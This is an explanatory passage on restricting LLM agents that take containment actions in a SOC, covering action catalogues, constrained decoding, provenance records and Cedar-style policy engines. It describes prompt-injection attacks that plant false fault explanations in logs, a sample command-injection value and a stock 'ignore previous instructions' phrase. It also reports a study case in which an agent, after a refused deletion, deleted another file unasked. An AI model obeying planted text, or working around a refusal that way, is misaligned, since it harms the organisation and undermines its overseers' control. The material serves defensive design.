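OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, from November 2023, defines a playbook as a structured file whose steps can run commands, branch on a condition, repeat, or start another playbook. Each step can have an owner, a time limit and a step to run if it fails. The file records who created the playbook, when it last changed and when it expires. It can also include the creator's estimate, from 0 to 100, of how much the playbook could disrupt the organisation. Only the creator may issue a new version or revoke the playbook, and a digital signature can reveal later tampering.

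CACAO has a place for most of the fields in the `isolate_host` entry, but the SOC has to enforce them itself. OASIS does not specify what software should do with a revoked playbook. If a playbook starts another one without naming a version, the latest version counts as valid. Someone could then alter what the first playbook does by changing the second, without any new review of the first. A SOC can prevent this by always naming the version.

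The format also permits commands for Bash, PowerShell and SSH, which can do almost anything on a computer. A CACAO playbook could therefore contain the same kind of loophole as `run_command`, particularly if the model supplies part of the command. Complex commands must use base64 encoding, so a reviewer has to decode them to see what they do.

Organisations cannot yet easily reuse each other's playbooks. OASIS expects most shared playbooks to need changes before they work elsewhere. SOARCA, a program that runs CACAO playbooks, supports only part of the specification, according to its developers in COSSAS's *Executable playbooks*.

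An OpenC2 command consists of one action and one target. To isolate WS-114, the software would send the action `contain` with a device as the target, identified by the computer's name. The 2024 draft of version 2.0 lists 20 actions, and OASIS forbids anyone to add more, although vendors may define new targets. Each device must be able to report which pairs of action and target it accepts. It also has different error codes for commands that are malformed, unauthorised or unsupported. These codes make a log of rejected requests more useful, because repeated requests for an unsupported action may mean that the catalogue is missing an action.

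A SOC needs to approve pairs of actions and targets, because approving the 20 OpenC2 actions alone would not be safe. For example, the action `start` can target a process, and the description of a process can include its full command line. A device that accepted this pair could run any program, as it could with `run_command`. The SOC should also set time limits, because an OpenC2 command without one stays in force indefinitely.

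Neither format helps choose a response. OASIS's *Open Command and Control (OpenC2) Language Specification Version 1.0* (2019) calls the language "necessary but insufficient" for a coordinated response and leaves the choice of response out of scope. The 2024 draft assumes that someone has already decided to act and that the sender has the authority to do so.

### Selecting actions without reading the results

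A closed list limits what a fooled model can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) describe a stricter design, the action-selector pattern, which aims to keep planted text away from the model altogether. The model translates a request into one or more predefined tool calls but never receives their results. If a tool fetches a log with planted instructions, the model never reads them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider such an agent immune to prompt injection.

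The pattern suits a SOC where an analyst makes the decision. The analyst types "take WS-114 off the network", the model returns `isolate_host` with the right identifier, and ordinary software runs the action and reports the result to the analyst.

But this model cannot investigate. The analyst or other software has to look up the login to DC-01, notice that a second machine needs attention and confirm that the isolation worked. The immunity also disappears if the SOC puts the alert itself into the request, because an attacker may have written part of the alert. The SOC could pass on only fields that attackers cannot write, such as the type of alert, but then an ordinary SOAR rule could often make the same choice.

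### The case for letting the model write its own actions

Every restriction described so far reduces the number of incidents the system can handle. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) argue that playbooks depend on experts to configure them, fall behind new attacks and system changes, and often prescribe steps too vague to carry out. They instead let a model write its response as free text.

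One of their examples involves a vulnerability that researchers discovered after the model's training. Given only the logs, the model suggests isolating the computer. When the software also supplies current information about the vulnerability, the model suggests a specific fix. A catalogue could offer only isolation until its owners added that fix.

To make free text more reliable, Hammar and colleagues first trained a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-14B, on 68,000 examples of incident logs with correct answers. During an incident, software adds current threat information to the logs, and the model writes three candidate actions. The model then simulates the outcome of each action, predicting when the attack will be contained, its scope known, the evidence safe, the attacker gone, the system hardened and the service restored. The software selects the action with the shortest predicted recovery.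 An action that doesn't bring recovery closer counts as a hallucination, even if it refers only to real machines.

The guarantee has two parts. The first covers cases in which at least one candidate is useful. The software will then choose a useful action, provided that

δ > 2η × J × (J′ + 1).

Here δ is the smallest improvement that any useful action makes, and η is the model's error in predicting the results of actions, on a scale from 0 to 2. J and J′ are the longest actual and predicted recovery times. This condition is hard to meet. If both recovery times are 13 steps and a useful action saves one step, η must be below about 0.003.

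The second part covers cases in which all N candidates are hallucinations. If each candidate has probability h of being a hallucination, the probability of this is hᴺ, which shrinks quickly as N grows. Hammar and colleagues estimated h from 30 sample actions. By their formula, the true value could be up to 28 percentage points higher than the estimate, at 99% confidence.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the candidates fail independently. If a model is wrong about 10% of actions because it completely misunderstands one incident in ten, all three candidates will fail in 10% of cases, not 0.1%. In the experiment, hallucinations fell roughly in a straight line as the number of candidates grew, more slowly than the theory predicts. Hammar and colleagues attribute this to running only three simulations per action.

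Their later system can also decline to choose. As Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, describe it, the model writes three candidates and predicts the remaining recovery time after each. The software then scores how well the predictions agree:

consistency = exp(−0.9 × variance of the predictions).

Identical predictions score 1, and very different ones score close to 0. If the score is 0.9 or below, the system abstains. It then gets feedback from an expert or a test copy of the network, adds this to the model's input and generates new candidates with the model. The threshold is strict enough to reject predictions of 10, 11 and 12 steps, which Hammar and colleagues use as an example of similar estimates but which score only about 0.55.

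The researchers set the threshold using 100 sets of candidates in which they had judged the selected action to be a hallucination, ranked by consistency. A new bad set from the same source is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it has at most a 5 in 101 chance, or just under 5%, of passing a threshold set at the 96th-lowest score. This limit applies only to bad choices, so if the model made 200 bad choices in 1,000 cases, at most about 10 would pass on average.

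The proof assumes that new incidents come from the same statistical distribution as the calibration examples. Attackers can break this assumption, either with a new kind of attack or with planted text that misleads the model in the same way each time. All three predictions might then agree on a mistake, and the system would act on it.

Hammar and colleagues tested the 2026 system on logs from 25 incidents. It needed an average of 12.02 actions per recovery, compared with 13.46 for the 2025 method. The best of three larger general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, needed 16.21. Because these figures are counts of actions, they do not show how quickly a SOC would recover. The abstention step seems to have helped, because hallucinated actions rose from 2% to 6% without it.

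The comparison probably overstates the 2026 system's advantage over the general-purpose models. When the system abstained, it received a written explanation of why its preferred action would or would not work, which is more help than the other models had. Those models also date from 2025, and newer ones might do better. More importantly, neither paper tested the method against playbooks, so the claim that generated actions improve on them is supported only by argument.

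Hammar and colleagues do not propose running the generated text automatically. In 2025 they recommended that a human validate it before execution in most cases, and in 2026 they called their plans a complement to playbooks.

### What a bound offers and what a list offers

A probability bound and a closed list deal with different errors. The bound concerns whether an action helps. In the invented firm, isolating DC-01 after a routine login would not bring recovery closer, so it would count as a hallucination and the consistency check might stop it, but the list would let it through. A bound also works for actions that nobody foresaw, and a SOC can adjust it by accepting more risk or asking for feedback more often.

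A list of approved actions guarantees that nothing outside it will run in any incident, even one in which an attacker has completely fooled the model, as long as the attacker cannot change the list or the program that enforces it. Engineers can check this guarantee before an incident by reading the entries. A 5% bound does not give this certainty, and an attacker who can make many attempts may eventually get past it.

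A SOC can combine the two by letting the model choose from the catalogue and applying the consistency check to its choices. When the system abstains, it would select `ask_person`. A short list might also strengthen the theoretical guarantee in the 2026 paper, because the bound on how much the system loses while learning from feedback grows with the square root of the number of possible actions. Hammar and colleagues set that number to 10 when they plotted the results, but free text allows an enormous number.

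The case against fixed lists is also stronger for repair than for containment. Both papers include a ransomware infection on a network of Windows XP servers. The correct response begins by disconnecting the infected server and blocking the attacker's address, and any reasonable catalogue would include both actions. It later calls for upgrading every server to a modern operating system. No SOC would make that a single automated action, but it belongs in a written plan for people to carry out. Containment needs only a few actions, and they change slowly because isolating a computer works against many kinds of attack. Repairs vary much more, so free text is more valuable there, and people usually have more time to check it.

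### How actions enter and leave the list

A catalogue can still become outdated, so someone has to maintain it. The log of rejected requests and the cases that the model passed to a person are good sources of new entries. A model could help draft an entry by describing the missing action, suggesting the parameters, and writing the script and the undo step. Participants in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* also thought that models could search existing playbooks for overlooked risks.

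A draft entry should stay separate from the live catalogue until a person has approved it, and the model should have no permission to edit that catalogue. Unlike a bad proposal, which affects one incident, a bad entry can affect every later incident. If the model wrote the draft after reading logs containing text planted by an attacker, that text could have led it to add an exception for the attacker's address. The reviewer therefore has to read the actual script, check whether any parameter could carry a command, and test both the action and its undo step on a spare machine.

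A new action can start with limited permissions. The system in *AgentSOC* first runs its actions in a dry-run mode, which records what would have happened. A SOC could then let the model recommend the action for a few weeks before allowing the action to run automatically.

*Automated Response Playbook Criteria* requires written criteria before a new playbook goes live and recommends regular reviews, such as every quarter. Any automated action that causes unintended harm triggers an immediate review. Expiry dates help enforce this schedule, but the software should warn the owner well in advance. Otherwise `isolate_host` could expire over a weekend, and the firm would find out only when it tried to contain an attack.

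## Filling in an action's parameters

The catalogue check does not stop a model from aiming an approved action at the wrong machine, a mistake the models often made in OpenSec. A SOC can narrow the choice of target by limiting what the model can write, replacing typed names with identifiers from the SOC's inventory, and recording the source of every value.

### What a schema can enforce

A schema is a machine-readable description of a valid answer. The schema for `isolate_host` would require the fields `host_id`, `incident_id` and `evidence_id` and forbid any others. It can also restrict each value to a closed list, called an enum, or to a set form, called a pattern, such as "WS-" followed by digits.

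An enum of the firm's machines gives much better protection than a pattern because it would exclude WS-1114, which fits the pattern but does not exist. However, according to OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, a schema can have at most 1,000 enum values, so the firm's 2,003 machines would not fit. According to Anthropic's equivalent guide, *Structured outputs*, its schemas cannot set a minimum or maximum for a number, so a program would have to check separately that a block lasts no more than 24 hours.

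### Limiting the output token by token

A program can check a finished answer against the schema and ask the model to try again if the answer doesn't match. Constrained decoding prevents mismatches while the model is writing.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model turns these scores into probabilities and picks a token. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains that constrained decoding adds a step before the software picks a token. The software works out which tokens could continue a valid answer and sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. If WS-114 and DC-01 are the only permitted targets and the model has written "WS-11", it can continue only with "4".

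Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, show what this does to accuracy. If the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same, and the correct answer is one of the permitted ones, then

P(correct, constrained) = P(correct, unconstrained) / Z.

Z is the product of the total probabilities that the model gave to permitted tokens at each step towards the correct answer. Z is never more than 1, so the constraint cannot make the correct answer less likely.

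The constraint can make a wrong answer more likely, though. Suppose each name is one token, and an unconstrained model would choose WS-114 in 60% of cases, the nonexistent WS-1114 in 25% and DC-01 in 15%. Removing WS-1114 makes Z equal to 0.75, which raises the share for WS-114 to 80% and the share for DC-01 to 20%. Some cases that would have caused an error a person could investigate therefore become valid orders to isolate DC-01, a domain controller. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) similarly concludes from experiments with small models that constraints hurt when they turn visible format failures into valid but wrong decisions.

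The formula also does not apply if the correct answer is missing from the list. If the infected machine is a contractor's laptop that nobody added to the inventory, every machine the model can name is wrong. The schema therefore has to allow `ask_person`.

### Accuracy, restraint and speed

Researchers disagree about whether, and why, structured answers make models less accurate. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing. For the six open-weight models, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing the format lowered it by 1.6. Three recent closed models lost little or no accuracy when the format was JSON, which most tool calls use.

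*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern in three open-weight models. Asking for JSON had a small effect, from a 5.7-point gain to a 3.4-point loss, but enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and attribute most reported losses to comparisons between different prompts and formats. When they kept both the same, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained output, and excluding invalid answers improved results by up to 17.4%. Because the results vary so much, a SOC has to test the exact model it plans to use.

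Letting the model reason before it fills in the fields is a sensible precaution. Lee and colleagues found that this recovered most of the lost accuracy. Anthropic's version already allows this because it constrains the final answer, not the model's thinking.

For containment, it matters more whether a constrained model still declines to act when it should. Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested this on three small Qwen3 models in English and Korean. Each request offered ten tools, and in half of the 400 requests none of them was suitable. The constrained models could still answer "None", but in four of the six combinations of model and language they correctly did so less often than when they wrote freely, by up to 29.5 points. They became better at choosing a tool when one was needed. Part of the change came from the constrained setting also cutting the answer off after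 one line.

*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports the same trade-off. A closed list raised one model's accuracy in choosing tools from 49.5% to 78.1%. On another test, it lowered a smaller model's reliability score from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because the list led the model to name a tool when none fitted. These models are much smaller than those a SOC would normally use for investigations, but the SOC can easily test for the risk by running harmless alerts with and without the constraint and counting how often the model chooses `no_action` or `ask_person`.

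Estimates of the delay vary even more. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) found that constrained answers from small models took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long. Li and colleagues measured at most 6% extra time for tool calls with their own software, so much of the delay probably depends on the implementation. The software also has to compile each new schema before using it, which took about 10 milliseconds with XGrammar-2 and more than 1,000 with its predecessor. Compile time matters to a SOC that lists each incident's machines in the schema, because every incident then needs a new one.

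Constrained decoding does not guarantee a usable answer. Both vendors warn that an answer may break the schema if the model refuses on safety grounds or reaches its length limit. Refusals can occur in security work, and Claude Opus 4.7 declined to work on one of the SecRespond servers. Anthropic's service returns a refusal with the status code for a successful request, so software that checks only that code would miss it. Anthropic also does not guarantee the capitalisation of enum values. The program that runs the actions therefore has to check every parameter again.

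### Picking a machine instead of typing its name

If the inventory is too large for an enum, the model can send a machine name such as "WS-114" to a tool that searches the inventory and returns the matching machine's identifier. The program that runs actions then accepts only identifiers the tool has returned during the same incident. If the search finds no match or more than one, the tool should return an error, never the closest match.

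The identifier should be one the firm never reuses, such as the device number in its EDR software. Computer names are less reliable because a firm may retire a laptop and give its name to the replacement. An analyst approving the action would still see the name and the owner, while the program would use the device number.

The schema also needs to let the model leave a target blank. According to *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026), a model that has ten fields to fill in an investigation report but evidence for only six will produce ten plausible values, and the four invented ones will sound just like the rest. OpenAI requires every field in a schema to be present, but developers can allow a field to be empty (`null`). The firm's software could treat an empty `host_id` as a request for a person to step in.

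### Finding the machine behind an address

Many alerts identify a computer only by its network address, which may belong to a different computer an hour later. On most office networks, a DHCP server assigns each computer an address for a limited time and then reuses it.

Suppose a firewall records suspicious traffic from 10.20.4.17 at 14:02, when WS-114 is using that address. WS-114 goes offline, and at 14:40 the DHCP server gives the address to WS-260. If the software looks up the current holder at 14:45, it will isolate WS-260 instead of WS-114. It has to search the DHCP records for the machine that held the address at 14:02. The clocks on the firewall and the DHCP server also need to match, because a time zone error could lead the software to yet another computer.

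Ordinary software can do this lookup exactly, so there is no reason to leave it to a model. Sometimes the records cannot show which machine is involved, for example when a whole branch office shares one address. The software should then look for another record that does, or pass the case to an analyst.

Accounts pose a similar problem because, as Manivannan and Alharthi explain, Amazon's cloud logs often attribute an action to a temporary credential instead of the lasting account behind it. If the SOC revokes only the temporary credential, an attacker who still controls the account can obtain another. The software has to trace the credential back to the account before anyone can disable that account.

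### Ranges, wildcards and commands

A single parameter value can affect far more targets than intended. If `isolate_host` accepted wildcards, `WS-*` would cut off all 2,000 workstations. If `block_address` accepted ranges, `10.0.0.0/8` would block 16,777,216 addresses, including the firm's own 10.20.4.17. Each parameter should therefore accept exactly one target. An analyst who needs to block a range can do it by hand.

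Both vendors' schemas can require a single address in the standard format, but more than four billion addresses fit that format. The program should also check that the address appears in the incident's records, which would stop most invented addresses. It should also check that the address is not on a list of those the firm depends on.

The program must also pass values as data, so that they cannot be run as commands. Suppose the script behind `isolate_host` adds the model's value to the end of `isolate --host` and runs the resulting text. If the value is `WS-114; shutdown DC-01`, many command-line programs treat the semicolon as the end of one command and run the rest as a second. The second command shuts down the domain controller, even though the catalogue has no shutdown action.

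To prevent this, the program can send the value to the EDR software in its own field, or start the script with the value as a separate argument. The EDR software would then search for a machine named `WS-114; shutdown DC-01` and find nothing. Even as a separate argument, a value that begins with a dash can cause trouble, because the script may read it as an option such as `--all`. Identifiers from the inventory avoid both problems, but free text, such as a ticket comment, can cause either one.

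### From 10,015 possible calls to 10

Suppose the firm's catalogue has five actions that each target one machine: isolate it, release it, scan it, restart it or collect evidence from it. The table shows the number of combinations of action and target that the model could propose under each restriction, ignoring the other fields. The pattern in the second row is "WS-" or "DC-" followed by one to four digits.

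| Restriction on the target | Possible calls | Can the model name WS-1114? | Can it isolate DC-01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any text | No practical limit | Yes | Yes |
| Text that fits the pattern | 111,100 | Yes | Yes |
| Any machine in the inventory | 5 × 2,003 = 10,015 | No | Yes |
| The two machines in the incident | 5 × 2 = 10 | No | Yes |

The last restriction removes 99.9% of the calls that the inventory would allow. A model that confuses WS-114 with WS-141 can no longer disrupt an unrelated employee's work. But isolating DC-01 is still one of the ten remaining calls, because DC-01 is part of the incident. Many serious incidents will involve important machines, since attackers try to reach them. Protecting DC-01 requires a rule about the machine itself, such as a limit based on its asset criticality.

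A short list can also omit a machine that the model needs to isolate. If the attacker moves from WS-114 to a third machine, the model cannot isolate that machine until the software adds it to the incident. The software therefore needs a rule for adding machines, and the rule must not depend on text that an attacker can write. If the software added every machine whose name appeared anywhere in the logs, an attacker could add DC-02 by typing "DC-02" as the username in a failed login.

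### Recording where each value came from

Provenance is a record of where a value came from and who could have written it. For a target, the record should identify the log entry and field it came from, and show whether an outsider could have written that field. In the invented incident, the software might hold these records.

| Value | Source | Who supplied the value | Could an outsider have written it? |
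|---|---|---|---|
| WS-114 | Device field of an EDR alert | The EDR software | No |
| DC-01 | Server field of a login record | DC-01 | No, unless the attacker controls DC-01 |
| DC-02 | Username field of a failed login | Whoever tried to log in | Yes |

The label has to apply to individual fields, because a single log entry often mixes both kinds. Manivannan and Alharthi divide Amazon's storage logs this way. Amazon determines the time, source address, credential and any error code. The visitor supplies the requested file name and the browser description, which Amazon copies into the log unchanged. Their system groups events using only the fields Amazon determines, so an attacker cannot change the grouping through the choice of file name.

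The surrounding software must attach these labels, because a model reporting its own sources could make a mistake or repeat a false claim from planted text, such as a log entry written to look like a verified EDR alert. It is safer for the model to point to a stored record and field, and for the program to fetch the value and its label, so that the model never retypes either. The vendors' tools do not necessarily provide this. Anthropic's citation feature links a model's statements to passages in documents, but it does not work with JSON outputs.

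If a containment action's target came only from a field that an outsider could have written, the firm could then refuse the action or send it to an analyst. This would guard against the names and addresses planted in OpenSec, which appeared only in such fields.

Provenance shows who wrote a value, but not whether the action is right. A firewall accurately records the addresses that WS-114 contacts, but an attacker who controls WS-114 can make it contact one of the firm's suppliers, hoping the SOC will block that supplier. The proposal to isolate DC-01 would also pass a provenance check whether the login was an attack or routine maintenance, because DC-01's name comes from a trusted field.

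### False explanations planted in telemetry

Attackers can also influence a decision without supplying the target. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) studied agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. They planted a false explanation of a fault and a fix that sounded reasonable but would make the system less secure, whereas many of the LogJack attacks gave the agent a command to run.

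The simulated attacker had no inside knowledge or special access. The attacker sent faulty requests to a public website, causing errors that the system logged along with the planted text. The errors also set off an alert, which prompted the agent to read the logs. The attacker wanted the fix to be installing software from a malicious source, returning to an older version with a known flaw, or weakening a security setting.

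Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials on three simulated applications, with two types of agent and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. On average, the agent chose the attacker's fix in 90% of trials. The most resistant pairing, an agent called Flash running GPT-4.1, did so in 82.2%. Another language model judged the results, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 or so they checked by hand. Both models are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

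The attack worked because the false explanations looked like part of the task. When the researchers replaced them with ten standard prompt injections, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, none succeeded. Two commercial or open-source detectors missed every false explanation, and a third caught 15%.

A human reviewer might also have missed the false diagnosis. In one case, the agent looked up the web server's exact version and added it to the attacker's explanation, which made the diagnosis look better researched.

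A closed catalogue would have blocked most of these fixes and most of the LogJack commands. But a false explanation could still lead a model to make the wrong choice from a short list, for example by attributing traffic from WS-114 to DC-01. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on AI systems in SOCs, though they did not test any.

### Removing outsiders' text before the model reads it

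The AIOpsShield defence hides text that outsiders wrote. Before the agent goes into service, a program sends a unique marker through every public input it can find, then searches the telemetry for the marker. Outsiders can write to any field where the marker appears. A language model then drafts a template for each kind of log entry to separate these fields from the rest.

When the agent later requests a log, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of the untrusted fields with neutral labels. A username containing a false explanation might become "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user failed to log in 50 times. Human analysts can read the original text.

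Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, and none succeeded. They also tested whether the missing text made the agent less useful by running 12 tasks based on ordinary faults three times each. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. The difference could easily be chance, but the test is small, and the agent failed about half of its runs either way.

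The defence depends on complete templates. If the setup misses a public input, or a software update adds a new log field, planted text can reach the agent again. Some logs are too irregular for a template to separate the fields. The templates cover only telemetry, so they would not stop an attacker who tampered with the agent's tools or another source it reads.

A SOC has a harder problem because outsiders' text is often the evidence. An agent repairing a misconfigured server rarely needs to know what a visitor typed, but an analyst must read a suspected phishing email to judge it, and a strange file name may be the first sign of an attack. A SOC could hide such text from the model that selects actions. A separate model with no tools would read it and return only a fixed verdict, such as "phishing" or "not phishing". But an attacker could still try to influence that verdict, as Pandey and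 Bhujang's attacks did even when the model had only a few permitted answers.

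## Checking each action against written policy

A policy engine checks every proposal against the firm's rules before anything runs. Under one rule, any analyst on duty may isolate a workstation, but isolating a domain controller needs the approval of the head of the SOC. The proposal to isolate DC-01 passes the catalogue and parameter checks, but those checks don't cover who is asking or what DC-01 does, and the rule depends on both.

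### Where the engine sits and what it receives

The policy engine sits between the model and the tools, so it can stop any tool call. Engineers could instead write the rules into each tool's code, which is also harder to bypass than instructions to the model. But AWS points out in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* that reviewers would then have to look for the rules in many places.

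*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) defines the engine's input as the agent's identity, the action, the target, all the arguments, and trusted facts from other systems. The engine uses these to decide whether to permit, deny or escalate the call.

Millstone and colleagues also divide the rule-writing between two groups. The team responsible for a system sets a limit on what any agent may do with it. The people who run an agent can narrow that limit but not widen it. In the firm, the endpoint security team could set the limit for the EDR software, and the SOC could then set a narrower one for its model.

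### A policy for the invented firm

Cedar is an open-source language that AWS developed for writing authorisation rules. This illustrative policy covers one action.

```
// Illustrative policy for the invented firm
permit (
  principal in Group::"analysts_on_duty",
  action == Action::"isolate_host",
  resource
)
when { context.alert_host == resource };

@escalate_to("head_of_soc")
forbid (
  principal,
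  action == Action::"isolate_host",
  resource
)
when { resource.kind == "domain_controller" };
```

The `principal` is whoever makes the request, here the junior analyst the model works for. The `resource` is the target, and `context` holds the circumstances. The permission lets an analyst on duty isolate a machine if a stored alert concerns it. The prohibition covers domain controllers.

According to Cedar's documentation, the engine denies any request that no permission covers, and a matching prohibition overrides every permission. If the firm adds `disable_account` to its catalogue and nobody writes a permission for it, the model cannot use it, so the omission is inconvenient rather than dangerous. Because prohibitions override permissions, a reviewer can read the rule about domain controllers without searching the rest of the policy for a permission that cancels it.

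Suppose the model proposes isolating both machines, and the EDR software on DC-01 has also raised an alert about the login. The engine evaluates the two requests as follows.

| Line of the policy | Isolate WS-114 | Isolate DC-01 |
|---|---|---|
| `principal in Group::"analysts_on_duty"` | True | True |
| `action == Action::"isolate_host"` | True | True |
| `context.alert_host == resource` | True | True |
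| Result of the permission | Matches | Matches |
| `resource.kind == "domain_controller"` | False | True |
| Result of the prohibition | Does not match | Matches |
| Decision | Allow | Deny |

Cedar returns only allow or deny. The line that begins with `@` is a label, which doesn't affect the decision. The firm's program reads the label on the rule that caused the denial and sends the request to the head of the SOC instead of rejecting it. Millstone and colleagues use labels in a similar way to name approvers and time limits. If several prohibitions match, the program should escalate only when all of them have such a label. Otherwise, it might ask a person to approve something the firm never allows.

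### Where the facts come from

The engine's decision is only as good as the facts it receives.

| Fact | Source | If it is missing | If it is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst is on duty | Login service and shift roster | Deny | Someone whose shift has ended can still isolate machines |
| The alert concerns the target | Stored alert, fetched by its `evidence_id` | Deny | An alert about an infection that analysts have already removed can justify a new isolation |
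| The target is a domain controller | Inventory | Allow | Analysts can isolate a new domain controller that the inventory still lists as a workstation |

A missing machine type is dangerous because Cedar skips any rule it cannot evaluate and decides using the others. If the inventory record for DC-01 has no `kind`, the prohibition causes an error and Cedar skips it, but the permission still matches, so the analyst can isolate the domain controller.

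One Cloud Please gives an example of this problem. A rule forbids connections to an administrative service unless a field shows that they came from the administrators' network. For all other connections, the software omits the field instead of setting it to false, so the prohibition fails with an error and Cedar allows them. Cedar reports the error alongside its decision, but the calling program has to check for it.

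The firm can close this gap by changing the permission's condition to `context.alert_host == resource && resource.kind == "workstation"`. A machine without a recorded type then matches no permission, so the engine denies the request. The prohibition is still worth keeping because it carries the escalation label and would override any broader permission that someone adds later. The program should also refuse to act whenever Cedar reports an error. Cedar's validator can catch a misspelt field name before deployment, as Cedar's guide to validation shows, but it checks only the rules, not the inventory records.

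A prohibition can also fail when the same identifier can be written in more than one format. Cedar's *Security requirement* on input formats describes a service that accepts an identifier in upper or lower case, with or without dashes. If the prohibition uses one format and the request uses another, the two don't match and the request goes through. The firm's program should convert every identifier to one format before it calls the engine.

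Some of the facts that a rule checks must never come from the model. In AWS's example of a shop, the customer's status comes from a signed login token, which the model cannot alter, while the quantity ordered comes from the model's tool call. A rule can safely limit a value that the model chooses, such as by refusing a block longer than 24 hours. But if the model could fill in `alert_host`, it could meet the evidence requirement by claiming that an alert exists. The model therefore supplies only the alert's number, and the program fetches the alert.

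### Progent and what follows a refusal

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy engine for AI agents. Each rule has an effect (allow or forbid), a tool name, conditions on the tool's arguments, and a fallback for when the rule blocks a call. A rule for the firm might look like this.

```
forbid isolate_host
when { host_id in ["DC-01", "DC-02", "DC-03"] },
fallback request user inspection
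```

The software checks the rules for the requested tool, testing prohibitions before permissions. The first rule whose conditions are met decides the outcome. If no rule applies, the software blocks the call. After blocking a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return a message to the agent. Shi and colleagues normally have it return the reason for the refusal and an instruction to try other tools or arguments.

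That message helps an agent finish an office task, but it could be harmful during containment. A model that is not allowed to isolate DC-01 might look for another way to take it offline, such as restarting it. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a study of a similar engine, describes a case in which the engine refused a file deletion that the user had requested. The agent then deleted a different file without being asked. The engine allowed this because the second file's number also appeared in the user's request, as a list number. When the engine refuses a containment action, it is usually safer for the model to stop and ask a person.

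In Progent, a language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, software that can prove logical statements, checks whether each change would allow any call that the old rules blocked. If so, the change needs approval. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically. In the tests, 6% of the changes needed approval.

In the latest reported results, Progent reduced the success rate of prompt injection attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a test that covers banking, messaging, travel and office work. On a second test, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the ASB attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless ones. These figures come from a deliberately weak setting in which the software approved every expansion of the rules. With a careful person reviewing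 the initial rules and each expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded.

Shi and colleagues found little loss of useful work, but Yu and colleagues got a worse result running Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a different model. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. The different model and the small number of tasks (16) may explain part of the gap, and Yu and colleagues were comparing Progent with their own system. Most of the successful attacks exploited bill-payment requests that did not name the recipient, so rules based on the request could not restrict who received the money.

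A SOC would have the same problem if an analyst typed "deal with this alert", because the request doesn't identify a machine. Shi and colleagues also assume that the initial request is trustworthy, but if the SOC starts the model automatically from an alert, an attacker may have written part of that request.

### Amazon's AgentCore Policy

Amazon offers a policy engine as a cloud service. It became available to all customers on 3 March 2026, in thirteen regions, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A customer attaches the engine to a gateway, which checks each tool call that passes through it. The engine denies any call that the customer has not written a permission for.

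The gateway also hides from an agent any tools that the policy would always deny. In the firm, this could hide an action that junior analysts are never allowed to use. It would not hide `isolate_host`, which they are allowed to use on workstations, so the engine still has to check each target.

According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, customers can write Cedar rules themselves or describe them in plain English for a language model to draft. Other software then checks whether the drafted rules permit too much or too little, or contain a condition that can never be true. The service logs every decision and supports rules that depend on earlier actions in the same session, which are useful for checking the order of steps in a plan.

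A customer can run the engine in a mode that records its decisions without enforcing them. AWS recommends this mode for testing. A SOC could use it to compare a new policy with its analysts' decisions for a few weeks before letting the policy block anything.

### Translating prose into rules

Most organisations have a written incident response policy, but turning it into code takes time. Two studies from 2026 used language models to do this.

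Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used Gemini 3 Pro to translate an 88-rule policy for a medical records agent into the policy language Cedar. Software checked each draft for errors, contradictions and references to tools that did not exist. A second model compared the draft's meaning with that of the original policy, and Gemini revised the draft using the results of both checks. Other researchers had previously coded only 23 of the 88 rules by hand.

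Mondl and colleagues tested the policy by replaying recorded agent runs through it. Of 300 runs of ordinary tasks, 89 included an attempt to change a medical record, and the policy blocked all 89. In two other sets of ordinary runs, it blocked 94.0% and 98.8% of the runs that included such an attempt.

The translated policy covers more than the hand-coded one, and the researchers present these figures as evidence of that. But the figures also mean that agents behaving as they did in the recordings could have changed almost no records. The rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before each change. The recorded agents had no reason to do either, because the original test had no safety policy. A live agent might comply after a refusal, but the researchers did not measure how many tasks it would then complete. Some rules came from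 an existing system's code rather than the written policy, so the block rates do not measure the translation alone.

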